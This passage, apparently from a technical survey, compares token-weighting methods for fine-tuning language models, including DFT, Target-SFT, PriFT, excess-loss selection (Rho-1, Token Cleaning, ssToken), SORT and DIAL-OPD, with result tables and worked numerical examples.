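The table compares the resulting targets in an invented example. The learner assigns probability 0.02 to the demonstrated token, 0.90 to token B and 0.08 to token C. In the first case, the demonstrated token is worth learning, and the teacher's probabilities, in the same order, are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. In the second, the demonstrated token is a mistake, C is correct, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.949.

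| Method | Lesson: demonstrated token | Lesson: B | Lesson: C | Slip: demonstrated token | Slip: B | Slip: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.040 | 0.882 | 0.078 | 0.040 | 0.882 | 0.078 |
| Teacher's probability as weight | 0.853 | 0.135 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.899 | 0.080 |
| Distillation without the label | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.949 |
| Target-SFT, η = 0.5 | 0.279 | 0.596 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.422 | 0.549 |

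For the lesson, Target-SFT trains the learner about 13 times as strongly as DFT, but less than a third as strongly as teacher weighting. For the slip, teacher weighting barely changes the learner, while Target-SFT moves it from B towards C, a token that isn't in the demonstration.

The blend is a geometric mean, so a token gets a high target only if both models give it some probability. If the learner initially gives the token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02, Target-SFT's first target for it is only about 0.024, even though the teacher gives it 0.85. That is far above DFT's target of 0.0002, but it means that Target-SFT introduces very unfamiliar knowledge gradually.

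Target-SFT also never sets the target for a demonstrated token below the learner's current probability p, because it adds to p regardless of the probability the teacher assigns. Suppose the learner gives a wrong demonstrated token 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.05, with the rest on one alternative. Distillation sets the target at 0.05, but Target-SFT with η = 0.5 sets it at 0.94, which strengthens the error.

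At η = 1, Target-SFT and teacher weighting give the demonstrated token the same target, p + T − pT, where p is the learner's probability for that token and T is the teacher's. Both methods therefore leave the same total probability for the other tokens, but teacher weighting divides it in proportion to the learner's probabilities, while Target-SFT uses the teacher's. Comparing the two at η = 1 would therefore measure the effect of using the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens.

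We can also work out where Target-SFT leads when demonstrations continue a single context in different ways. If q(v) is the share of demonstrations that continue with v, the average target is q(v)p(v) plus the blend's probability for v times a constant. Setting this equal to p(v) gives an endpoint proportional to

T(v) / (1 − q(v))^(1/η).

Suppose 70% of the demonstrations continue with a slip and 30% with the correct token, and the teacher assigns these probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. After training, the learner makes the slip 21% of the time at η = 1, 38% at η = 0.5 and 88% at η = 0.2, compared with 70% under plain fine-tuning and 100% under DFT. A small η brings back DFT's preference for the most frequent token, and the teacher can limit this only if η is large enough.

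### Target-SFT against distillation

Xie and colleagues compared the methods in ten combinations of model and training set. The mathematics sets were 67,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT and 15,000 checked DeepSeek-R1 solutions from OpenR1. The medical set was m23k, with 23,000 reasoning examples. Their distillation baseline gave 80% of the loss weight to matching the teacher and 20% to the demonstrated token.

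In eight of the ten settings, the teacher was a version of the learner, the same size, that its developers had trained further to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, was paired with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Only Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a larger teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The table gives Avg@16 in per cent, and the third column shows the better result from plain fine-tuning and DFT in each setting.

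| Training data | Learner | Best without a teacher | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-CoT | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.2 | 17.8 | 26.9 |
| NuminaMath-CoT | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| NuminaMath-CoT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.3 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| OpenR1 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenR1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.0 | 25.3 | 41.2 |
| OpenR1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.6 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
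| m23k | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.5 | 33.9 | 37.7 |
| m23k | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| m23k | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| m23k | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

Target-SFT had the highest average in every setting. It beat distillation by 9.1 points on average in mathematics and 3.2 in medicine. Distillation beat the best teacher-free method in only three settings, so access to a teacher didn't guarantee an improvement.

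The more important test of a teacher's value is the comparison with the best method that doesn't use one. Target-SFT led that method by an average of 3.0 points, but its largest lead, 9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OpenR1, isn't a fair measurement. In that setting, Xie and colleagues sampled answers from the two teacher-trained models at a temperature of 0.7 with the least likely tokens cut off, while elsewhere they used a temperature of 1.0 without a cut-off. The lower temperature and cut-off usually raise mean accuracy. Without that setting, the average lead is 2.4 points, and the lead is 0.3 points or less in two of the remaining nine settings.

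Tuning doesn't seem to explain Target-SFT's lead over distillation. Target-SFT used one of three values of η, while distillation kept the same 80% share throughout the main comparison. But when Xie and colleagues varied both settings for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on NuminaMath-CoT, Target-SFT scored between 34.3% and 38.1%, and distillation scored between 18.3% and 30.8%. Target-SFT's lowest score was higher than distillation's best and DFT's 32.9%.

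They also replaced the teacher's adaptive share, 1 − p, with a constant, this time on OpenR1. Accuracy was 28.5%, 39.1% and 31.8% with constants of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, compared with 41.2% for the adaptive version. Adapting the teacher's influence to each token therefore added about 2 points over the best constant, which did about as well as DFT, at 39.0% on the same data without a teacher.

The comparison uses only mean accuracy, so it's unclear whether Target-SFT preserves coverage, the measure on which DFT and PriFT differed most. The results tables also leave out the teachers' own scores, so a developer who already has an instruction-tuned sibling of the same size can't tell whether the fine-tuned learner would be any better than using that sibling directly.

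### Borrowing a scorer in PriFT

Wang and colleagues tested the teacher's other use, setting the weight on the demonstrated token. They kept PriFT-prob's rule but replaced the learner's frozen checkpoint with a different base model.

| Learner | Scoring model | Avg@16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Its own checkpoint | 31.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.4 | 59.9 |
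| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Its own checkpoint | 15.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 47.3 |

The larger mathematics model was a worse scorer for the smaller model in its family than the smaller model's own checkpoint, mainly on Pass@16, which was 3.8 points lower. A general model improved slightly with a scorer of the same size that had mathematical training. Three runs of PriFT-prob on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for Avg@16 and 1.0 for Pass@16, so the Pass@16 loss looks real, but the general model's gains could partly be luck.

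Both frozen, borrowed scorers still gave better coverage than DFT, whose scores come from the learner and change as it trains. DFT's Pass@16 was 54.2% on the mathematics model and 44.3% on the general one. On the general model, though, DFT had higher mean accuracy, at 18.5%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the learner's own checkpoint is the best scorer for it. One possible reason is that a stronger model assigns high probabilities to more of the demonstration's tokens. As these probabilities approach 1, the weights become more uniform, and training becomes more like plain fine-tuning. The stronger model's weights also don't reflect what the learner can do. A 7B model may assign high probability to text that skips a step of algebra because it can do the step internally. The resulting high weight then trains a 1.5B model to skip a step that it can't yet do.

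These results don't show that a large gap in ability is itself harmful. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was only moderately ahead of its sibling before training, at 21.0% Avg@16 against 15.1%, and a 70B teacher helped a 1B learner in the GSM8K test. However, that teacher was instruction-tuned and supplied probabilities for alternative tokens, with at least half of the target probability reserved for the demonstrated token.

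Wang and colleagues then added those alternatives to their own test, with the 7B base model still as teacher. They kept the teacher-weighted loss on the demonstrated token and added β times the distillation loss terms for all other tokens. Setting β = 0 gives PriFT-prob with the teacher as scorer, and β = 1 gives pure distillation.

| β | Avg@16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 59.9 |
| 0.25 | 21.9 | 58.7 |
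| 0.5 | 17.1 | 54.9 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 48.6 |

Adding the teacher's probabilities for other tokens to the target severely hurt the learner, which at β = 1 ended below its untuned accuracy of 15.1%. Even a small β has a large effect on surprising tokens, because the demonstrated token's share of the target is T / (T + β(1 − T)). With β = 0.25, that share is 80% if the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.5, but under 8% if the teacher gives it 0.02. At β = 1 the demonstrated token gets no extra weight in the target and only serves as context for later positions.

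### How both results can hold

One group found that a teacher's alternatives help, and the other found that they cut accuracy by more than half. Both trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for one pass on NuminaMath-CoT data and sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, but three differences between the experiments seem to matter.

Xie and colleagues also trained this learner with pure distillation, with no loss on the demonstrated token, and it reached 22.8%. Wang and colleagues got 11.8% with the same procedure. Their training sets differed in size, but the most obvious difference is that Xie and colleagues used a 1.5B instruction-tuned teacher and Wang and colleagues used a 7B base model. A base model gives probability to any plausible continuation, including other formats and wrong steps, while an instruction-tuned model has already been trained to favor answers. When a learner copies a whole distribution,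 a small teacher that has learned the task may be better than a larger one that hasn't.

The label also affected accuracy, which rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when Xie and colleagues gave 20% of the distillation loss to the demonstrated token. Wang and colleagues left out any such term, and they warn that their test therefore isn't a comparison with standard distillation. They also left out temperature scaling, a common way to adjust how sharply a teacher's probabilities favour its top choices.

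The methods also differ in where the teacher has influence. When the learner already gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.98, Target-SFT gives the blend only 2% of the target, so it pushes that token's probability even closer to 1. Pure distillation matches the teacher everywhere, including its small probabilities for bad tokens at easy positions, which add up over a long answer. If each of 300 tokens has a 0.5% chance of ruining the solution, only 22% of answers avoid being ruined, compared with 74% if the chance is 0.1%.

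That arithmetic would explain why mean accuracy fell so much faster than coverage in the β test. At β = 0.25, the learner could still solve nearly as many problems at least once, but it went wrong far more often. The arithmetic can't explain the whole decline, since pure distillation left the learner with lower mean accuracy than either it or its teacher started with. The rest may be because teacher forcing trains the learner only to continue partial solutions it didn't generate itself.

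The two results therefore support different claims. Wang and colleagues showed that an untuned base model is a poor source of alternatives. Xie and colleagues showed that an instruction-tuned model can be a good source, provided that the learner keeps some loyalty to the demonstration and to its own distribution. A cleaner test would use the same instruction-tuned teacher first to weight the demonstrated token alone and then, through Target-SFT at η = 1, to supply the alternatives too. Neither group reports that comparison, so the contribution of the alternatives remains uncertain. (Subtracting the learner's score from the teacher's would be a third way to use a teacher.)

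### When a teacher wrote the demonstrations

Developers often train on responses that a stronger model wrote. If that model also scores them, a low probability means that it sampled a token it rarely samples in that context. Such tokens appear regularly when a model samples from its full distribution. If tokens with a probability below 0.02 together make up 1% of the probability at each position, a 500-token response will contain about five of them. Sampling at a low temperature, or from only the most likely tokens, removes most of them.

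Such a token may be an accident, such as a clumsy word or a wrong digit, or it may be the step that made a solution work. Developers usually keep only responses with correct answers, which makes a rare token more likely to be one that helped. Suppose that a teacher opens a hard problem with an unusual idea 2% of the time, and that it solves the problem in 60% of those attempts but only 5% of the others. The unusual idea then appears in about 20% of the correct solutions. Plain fine-tuning on those solutions would teach the learner to try the idea 20% of the time. Weighting by the teacher's probability would reduce that to 0.5%, which is less often than the teacher tried the idea before filtering.

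By contrast, the share of an accident that halves the chance of success falls from 2% before filtering to about 1% afterwards. In general, a token's frequency among the correct solutions, divided by the teacher's probability for it, equals the success rate after that token divided by the overall success rate. A developer with many samples per problem could estimate this ratio to tell decisive turns from accidents. The teacher's probability alone isn't enough to distinguish them when there is only one demonstration per problem.

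The teacher's uncertainty isn't conclusive either. In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which a model writes a solution and a copy of the same model, with the correct answer in its prompt, acts as teacher. They took Qwen3-4B solutions that reached the right answer and found positions where the teacher's probabilities were spread over several tokens. At each position, they inserted the teacher's preferred alternatives and let the model continue without the answer in its prompt, to test whether it would still reach the right answer.

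The alternatives still led to the correct answer at 271 positions and usually failed at 8, so when the teacher was uncertain in this sample, there were nearly always several workable options. The spread of the teacher's probabilities hardly predicted where the alternatives would fail. The best of four uncertainty measures ranked a failing position above a harmless one 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking positions by how early they came in the solution did so 83% of the time, though with only 8 failures the 95% interval runs from 66% to 95%.

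Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore gave early tokens less weight when training the learner to match the teacher. The weight rises from about 0.29 at the start of a solution to 1 at the end. Mean accuracy rose by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.1 points on AIME 2025, but the average gain over four benchmarks was only 0.4 points. On two other models, the average gain was between 0.35 and 0.5 points. A method that adapted to the teacher's entropy lost about a point on average.

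Copying this rule for teacher-written demonstrations would be a mistake. The rule comes from a setting where the learner trains on the teacher's whole distribution, including the early alternatives that fail. A filtered demonstration, by contrast, contains the token that led to a correct answer. If other choices at that point would have failed, that token is probably decisive, and the same finding is a reason to give it more weight.

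For ordinary teacher-written data, a scorer other than the model that wrote the data may be the better choice. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions in ScaleQuest-Math, but Wang and colleagues scored them with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen base of the model they were training. PriFT-prob improved mean accuracy and raised Pass@16 by 1.5 points over plain fine-tuning, to 70.0%, while DFT lowered it by 5.7 points. The frozen base's scores indicate how far a token is from what the learner would have written, which can evidently be useful even when a capable model wrote the data, though they don't indicate how deliberately that model chose the token.

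## Scoring with the gap between two models

A teacher's probability is highest for tokens that any competent model could predict. Suppose the teacher gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.99 and the learner gives it 0.98. The learner has almost nothing left to learn from the bracket, but weighting tokens by the teacher's probability still favours it over a fact the learner doesn't know, to which the teacher gives 0.85. The learner's own surprise can be just as high for a mistake in the training text as for missing knowledge. Several methods therefore rank tokens by the difference between two models' surprise, on the view that neither model's surprise is informative alone.

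### Excess loss

A token's excess loss is the learner's loss on it minus the loss of a second model, called the reference. Each loss is a negative logarithm, so the difference equals log(r/p), where r is the reference's probability for the token and p is the learner's. The table gives the excess loss in nats (using natural logarithms) for the bracket and for the three tokens from the opening example, with the teacher as the reference.

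| Token | Learner's probability | Reference's probability | Learner's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 0.02 | 0.85 | 3.91 | 0.16 | 3.75 |
| Alternative wording | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.91 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| Closing bracket | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slip | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.91 | 6.91 | −3.00 |

Missing knowledge scores highest, and the slip scores lowest. The bracket scores almost zero because both models already predict it. An arbitrary name that neither model can predict also scores about zero if both give it the same small probability.

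If a method keeps recomputing the learner's loss, the score falls as the learner catches up. The excess loss drops to 1.04 when the learner's probability for the missing fact reaches 0.30, and to zero when the two models assign it the same probability. This feedback loop is the opposite of DFT's because it moves training towards tokens on which the learner is still behind.

### Rho-1

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied excess loss to individual tokens in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text. They first tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low on 51% of the held-out tokens, stayed high on 11%, rose on 12% and fell noticeably on 26%. The team then looked for a way to pick out the tokens in this last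 group, which the model was clearly learning.

The reference was a copy of the starting model trained on half a billion tokens of clean mathematical text, partly written by GPT models. The learner then processed the web pages in full, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch counted towards its training loss. These made up 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B.

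Across nine mathematics benchmarks, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% when it trained with token selection and 21.6% when it trained on every token. Mistral-7B averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without it. After the team fine-tuned both versions of each model on the same 69,000 worked solutions, the advantage of selection fell to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 points for Mistral-7B, on a partly different set of benchmarks.

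The clean data seems to explain most of the gain. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference on the web pages themselves and selected tokens by the reference's loss and entropy. On the six benchmarks that both experiments cover, TinyLlama averages 21.5% with all tokens, 24.8% with the reference trained on web pages and 44.1% with the one trained on clean data. The scoring rules also differ, so the comparison isn't exact. But the model trained on every token had no access to the clean mathematics, and selection indirectly passed on what the reference had learned from it.

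### Token Cleaning

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, adapted the method to fine-tuning. They started with 50,000 instruction examples that had already passed a quality filter, and fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of them to make the reference model. They then scored every response token by the base model's loss minus the reference model's, and trained on the top 60%. Both models stay fixed, so the scores don't change as the model being trained learns, unlike Rho-1's.

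They rank tokens across the whole dataset, whereas their version of Rho-1's rule ranks tokens within each response and keeps the top 60%. That rule keeps the same share of tokens from a poor response as from a good one.

A second version updates the reference. It splits the data into five parts and fine-tunes a model on all of the first. That model selects tokens from the second part, trains on them, selects from the third, and so on. The last reference is also the finished model. (The paper's text compares each reference with the original base model, while its algorithm listing compares it with the previous reference.)

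The table gives mean scores over seven general benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | All tokens | Random 60% | Rho-1's rule | Fixed reference | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

Dropping 40% of the tokens at random lowered scores by at most half a point, so many tokens contributed little. Selecting tokens by excess loss with a fixed reference model raised scores by 1.1 to 2.2 points over training on all tokens. Updating the reference model helped on the two LLaMA models but not on Mistral-7B.

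The gains were uneven across benchmarks. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, two thirds of the updated version's improvement came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the updated version scored slightly lower than training on all tokens. These results weakly support the idea that excess loss identifies missing facts, although general instruction data may contain few facts for the model to learn.

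Updating the reference can also magnify its weaknesses. Pang and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, because a reference that has improved at a task selects better tokens for it and improves further, and the reverse happens when it has got worse. Over four rounds on LLaMA-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA rose from 45.5% to 51.1%, while MMLU fell from 57.3% to 56.2%.

They also derive a condition under which cleaning should help: the benefit of removing unhelpful tokens must outweigh the harm of training on fewer tokens. This condition is very easy to meet. With ten million tokens and 60% kept, it holds at 90% confidence if the share of wrongly labelled tokens falls by just 0.03 percentage points. But the derivation assumes that tokens are independent, and tokens from the same response are not, so the condition is of little use for predicting when cleaning will work in practice.

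A more capable reference was often worse. Pang and colleagues tried LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference for LLaMA-3.2-3B. It scored 11 points higher than the usual reference on MMLU and 9 points higher on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but fine-tuning on the tokens selected with it gave slightly lower scores on both. On TyDiQA, where the 8B model did badly, the score fell from 52.6% to 39.2%. Only ARC-Challenge, a science test, improved, by 0.7 points.

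One suggested reason is that the 8B model may be no better than the usual reference on the kinds of example in the training data. Another possible reason is that a fine-tuned copy shares most of the base model's tendencies, which cancel in the subtraction and leave mainly the effect of the fine-tuning. The gap between two unrelated models also reflects differences in size, style and earlier training.

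### Comparing the learner with its own past

Both methods need a separately trained reference. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the learner with an earlier version of itself, either the starting checkpoint or a moving average of past parameters. The score is the earlier model's loss minus the current model's, so it is highest for the tokens on which the learner has improved most.

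At the first step the two models are identical, so every token scores zero. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that early selection by loss is therefore nearly random. They combine the gap score, in equal parts, with one based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. A response token gets a higher attention score if it draws more on the prompt, which they take as a sign that it matters to the task.

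The table gives their averages over ten benchmarks, in per cent. All the selection methods keep 60% of the tokens, or 80% for the 14B model. The Token Cleaning column shows whichever of its two versions did better.

| Model | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
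| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

ssToken came first on every model, by 0.3 to 1.7 points over Token Cleaning. Its loss score and its attention score each beat training on all tokens when used alone, so the result doesn't depend entirely on attention.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Rho-1 and Token Cleaning did worse than training on all tokens, possibly because their reference model was a poor guide. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA score from 56.3% to 50.5%, and Token Cleaning lowered it to 46.1%. If fine-tuning makes the reference model worse at a task, excess loss will favour the tokens that made it worse.

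Measuring past progress also brings back a form of the feedback loop. A token whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.85 scores 3.75, the highest in the running example, although the learner has little left to learn from it. A token still at 0.02 scores zero. An error that recurs throughout the data will also show progress, because the learner can learn it. Updating the earlier model to follow the learner lowers the scores for old progress, but it doesn't distinguish learning correct tokens from learning errors.

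### With and without a plan

One model can also supply both scores if it reads the token in two different contexts. *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called SORT, within reinforcement learning. SORT trains separately on verified solutions to problems where every sampled answer is wrong, since reinforcement learning gets no signal from those problems.

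The learner first reads the solution and writes a plan of its main steps. It then scores each token of the solution twice, once given only the problem and once given the plan as well. Tokens that open a new case, discard a possibility or begin a check become much more probable with the plan, while the probabilities of routine algebra and formatting tokens change little.

SORT uses this gap to adjust DFT's weight, p, which is the token's probability without the plan. It multiplies p by the square root of s/p, where s is the token's probability with the plan. This gives √(ps), the geometric mean of the two probabilities. If the plan raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.85, its weight is 0.13, compared with 0.02 under DFT. If the plan makes no difference, the weight stays at 0.02.

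With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the four versions gave these mean scores in per cent.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Two other reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| With solutions weighted by p (DFT) | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| With solutions weighted by s | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| With solutions weighted by √(ps) | 43.5 | 50.1 |

Combining the two probabilities worked better than using either alone, though Duc and colleagues don't test the raw gap as a weight. On the other two models, SORT beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.0 points in mathematics with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.0 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 2.0, but its table shows 68.8% and 69.8%.)

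The plan comes from the solution, so it can't expose the solution's mistakes. In the problem about the two Mondays, a plan that included counting back three weekdays would make the wrong "3" more probable. Using verified solutions limits this risk, but ordinary demonstrations would need to be checked for mistakes before SORT's scores were reliable.

### Tokens improbable under both models

The main weakness of excess loss is that it depends only on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, not on how large they are. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the reference gives it 0.8, the excess loss is log 10, or 2.30. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001 give the same score. The first token is likely under the reference, but the second is very unlikely under both models, and a tenfold difference between such small probabilities may mean little.

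*DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such tokens in on-policy distillation, where the learner writes its own responses and a teacher scores them. Each token's reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's. This is the same quantity as excess loss, but here a negative value pushes the token's probability down. The learner was Qwen3-0.6B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B.

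When training used only the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 25.6%. Tokens to which both models gave a probability of at most 1% made up 21% of the selection but half of the total reward. Replacing them with the next-ranked tokens outside this group raised accuracy to 38.4%. The same replacement added 7.2 points when training used 15% of the tokens and 6.4 points when it used 20%. Replacing an equal number of selected tokens at random helped less.

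The test shows these tokens did harm, but the baseline seems fragile. Training on all tokens reached only 30.2%, and training on a random 80% of them also reached 38.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small learner's limited capacity to absorb noisy signals. Random selection helped a 4B learner much less.

The results also come from text the learner wrote, and nobody has run the replacement test on demonstrations. Tokens improbable under both models may be more common in demonstrations, because someone else chose the words. Such tokens were common in the three responses that Xie and colleagues marked up. On the other hand, extreme ratios have a large effect in on-policy distillation because it multiplies each update by the log ratio, whereas Token Cleaning gives every selected token a weight of 1. If Token Cleaning selects the token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001, that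 token gets the same strong pull as in standard fine-tuning, while a teacher weight would have cut the pull to a thousandth.

To restore scale, DIAL-OPD multiplies the absolute log ratio by the logarithmic mean of the two probabilities, (r − p)/log(r/p), raised to the power β. With β = 0 the score is the absolute log ratio, and with β = 1 it is the absolute difference in probability.

| Learner's and reference's probabilities | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
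|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.8 | 2.30 | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 and 0.05 | 6.21 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Across four teacher-learner pairs, training on the top 40% of tokens by this score beat training on all tokens by up to 5.25 points in mean accuracy. The last row shows a drawback of the correction. The probability of a rare drug name that the reference model has begun to learn might rise 500-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.05, but ranking by the plain difference would put it far below a common word whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. SORT's geometric mean also depends on scale, giving weights of 0.25 for the first pair and 0.0003 for the second.

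### Adding a weaker teacher

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second teacher that is weaker than the learner, again on text that the learner writes. The method covers the learner's 16 most probable tokens at each position. Training raises a token's probability if the strong teacher gives it a higher probability than the learner does and the weak teacher gives it a lower one. Training lowers the token's probability if the order is reversed. Each difference must exceed 0.05, which excludes any token to which all three models give a very low probability.

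They first checked whether this ordering identifies choices that matter. On 50 problems that the weak teacher had failed in all eight attempts, they let a teacher write four tokens at positions that met the condition, and then the learner continued. Accuracy generally rose when the strong teacher took over more often and fell when the weak teacher took over more often. Both effects were larger than when they chose positions by the overall mismatch between the models' predictions.

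A ratio with no such margin can cause problems, as it did for a rival method in their tests. This method adds the log ratio between a better and a worse model to the learner's logits and uses the result as a teacher. In one question-answering task, the strong teacher gave a wrongly formatted opening token an average probability of 1.25%, but the constructed teacher gave it 71%. The trained model began its answers with that token, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.2% to 3.4%.

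In mathematics, Hou and colleagues pooled 173 competition problems and counted those that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. When the learner and teachers all had about 1.5 billion parameters, the learner trained with their method solved 134, the strong teacher solved 131 and the best rival method solved 130. When the learner was Qwen3-1.7B and the teachers were the 4B and 0.6B models, the learner and the strong teacher each solved 113, and the best rival solved 100. The training set contained only problems that the strong teacher could solve and the weak one couldn't, which favors their method, but the method also led by two problems when they trained the 1.5B learner on the full dataset.

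Only part of this could carry over to weighted demonstrations, because a non-negative weight can't lower a token's probability. In the 1.5B setting, raising probabilities alone solved 133 of the 173 problems, and lowering them alone solved 126. But on Omni-Math, with one attempt per problem, lowering alone scored 26.8% and raising alone 21.0%. Demonstration weights would keep most of the benefit to coverage but miss much of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

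### Why fine-tuning helps one reference and spoils another

Token Cleaning relies on a fine-tuned reference, yet Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned references gave worse token weights than the original checkpoint. Both results can hold because the methods use the reference differently. PriFT uses the reference's probabilities as weights, so it benefits when they are independent of the training data, and fine-tuning the reference on similar data makes them less independent. Excess loss measures what fine-tuning changes, so an untouched checkpoint is useless as the reference at the start of training, when the excess loss is zero for every token.

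In the earlier two-token example, the demonstrations use a mistaken token, A, 70% of the time and the correct token, B, 30% of the time. The base model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.8. Without weights, the learner would choose A 70% of the time. Weights from the base model reduce this to 23%. But if the reference model has trained on similar data until its probabilities match the frequencies in the demonstrations, its weights increase the learner's rate of choosing A to 84%.

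Subtracting one model's loss from the other's doesn't solve this problem either. The reference's loss is 1.95 nats below the base's on A and 0.98 above it on B, so excess loss also favours the slip. It avoids the slip only if the reference learned from cleaner data, as in Rho-1, or if the errors are too irregular to learn. Fine-tuning on other examples will make a convention of the field more probable, but not a single miscalculation. Subtraction therefore detects what a fine-tuned reference learned from its training data, which is useful when that data was good.

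This explanation fits the results, but neither group tested the same reference both ways. Their tasks also differed, as one used medical questions and the other used general instructions. The worst references in the PriFT test had been trained with DFT, and their distorted probabilities would probably make the gaps misleading too. Testing one reference both ways would matter most when the base model has little knowledge of the subject, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. The frozen base would then give low weights to nearly all the important tokens, while a reference with even a little sound training could show which of them are learnable.

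## When a surprising token is an error and when it is missing knowledge

Scoring token surprise with a frozen base model improves training if the tokens that surprise it are mostly errors, but harms training if they are mostly facts the model never learned. Scoring with the current policy carries the same risk early in training. Li, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that the balance depends on how much of the subject the model learned in pretraining, and tested this on seven kinds of task.

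### Strong and weak priors

A model's prior is what it predicts before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measure its strength by the mean probability that the untuned model assigns to the training tokens. By that measure, the prior is strong in mathematics, intermediate in medicine and almost absent in the text-art puzzles, where the model must read a word drawn in characters. They compare plain fine-tuning with their −p objective, which makes the same updates as DFT. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent.

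| Task | Learner | Untuned | Plain | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Low-resource languages | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
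| Text-art puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Text-art puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

DFT beat plain fine-tuning on all four mathematics models, but did worse on all four puzzle models and on both language models in each of seven languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Nepali. In medicine the gap never exceeded 1.7 points. The same LLaMA-3.1-8B checkpoint gained 4.1 points from DFT in mathematics and lost 4.6 in the low-resource languages, so whether a model has a strong prior depends on the subject as well as the model.

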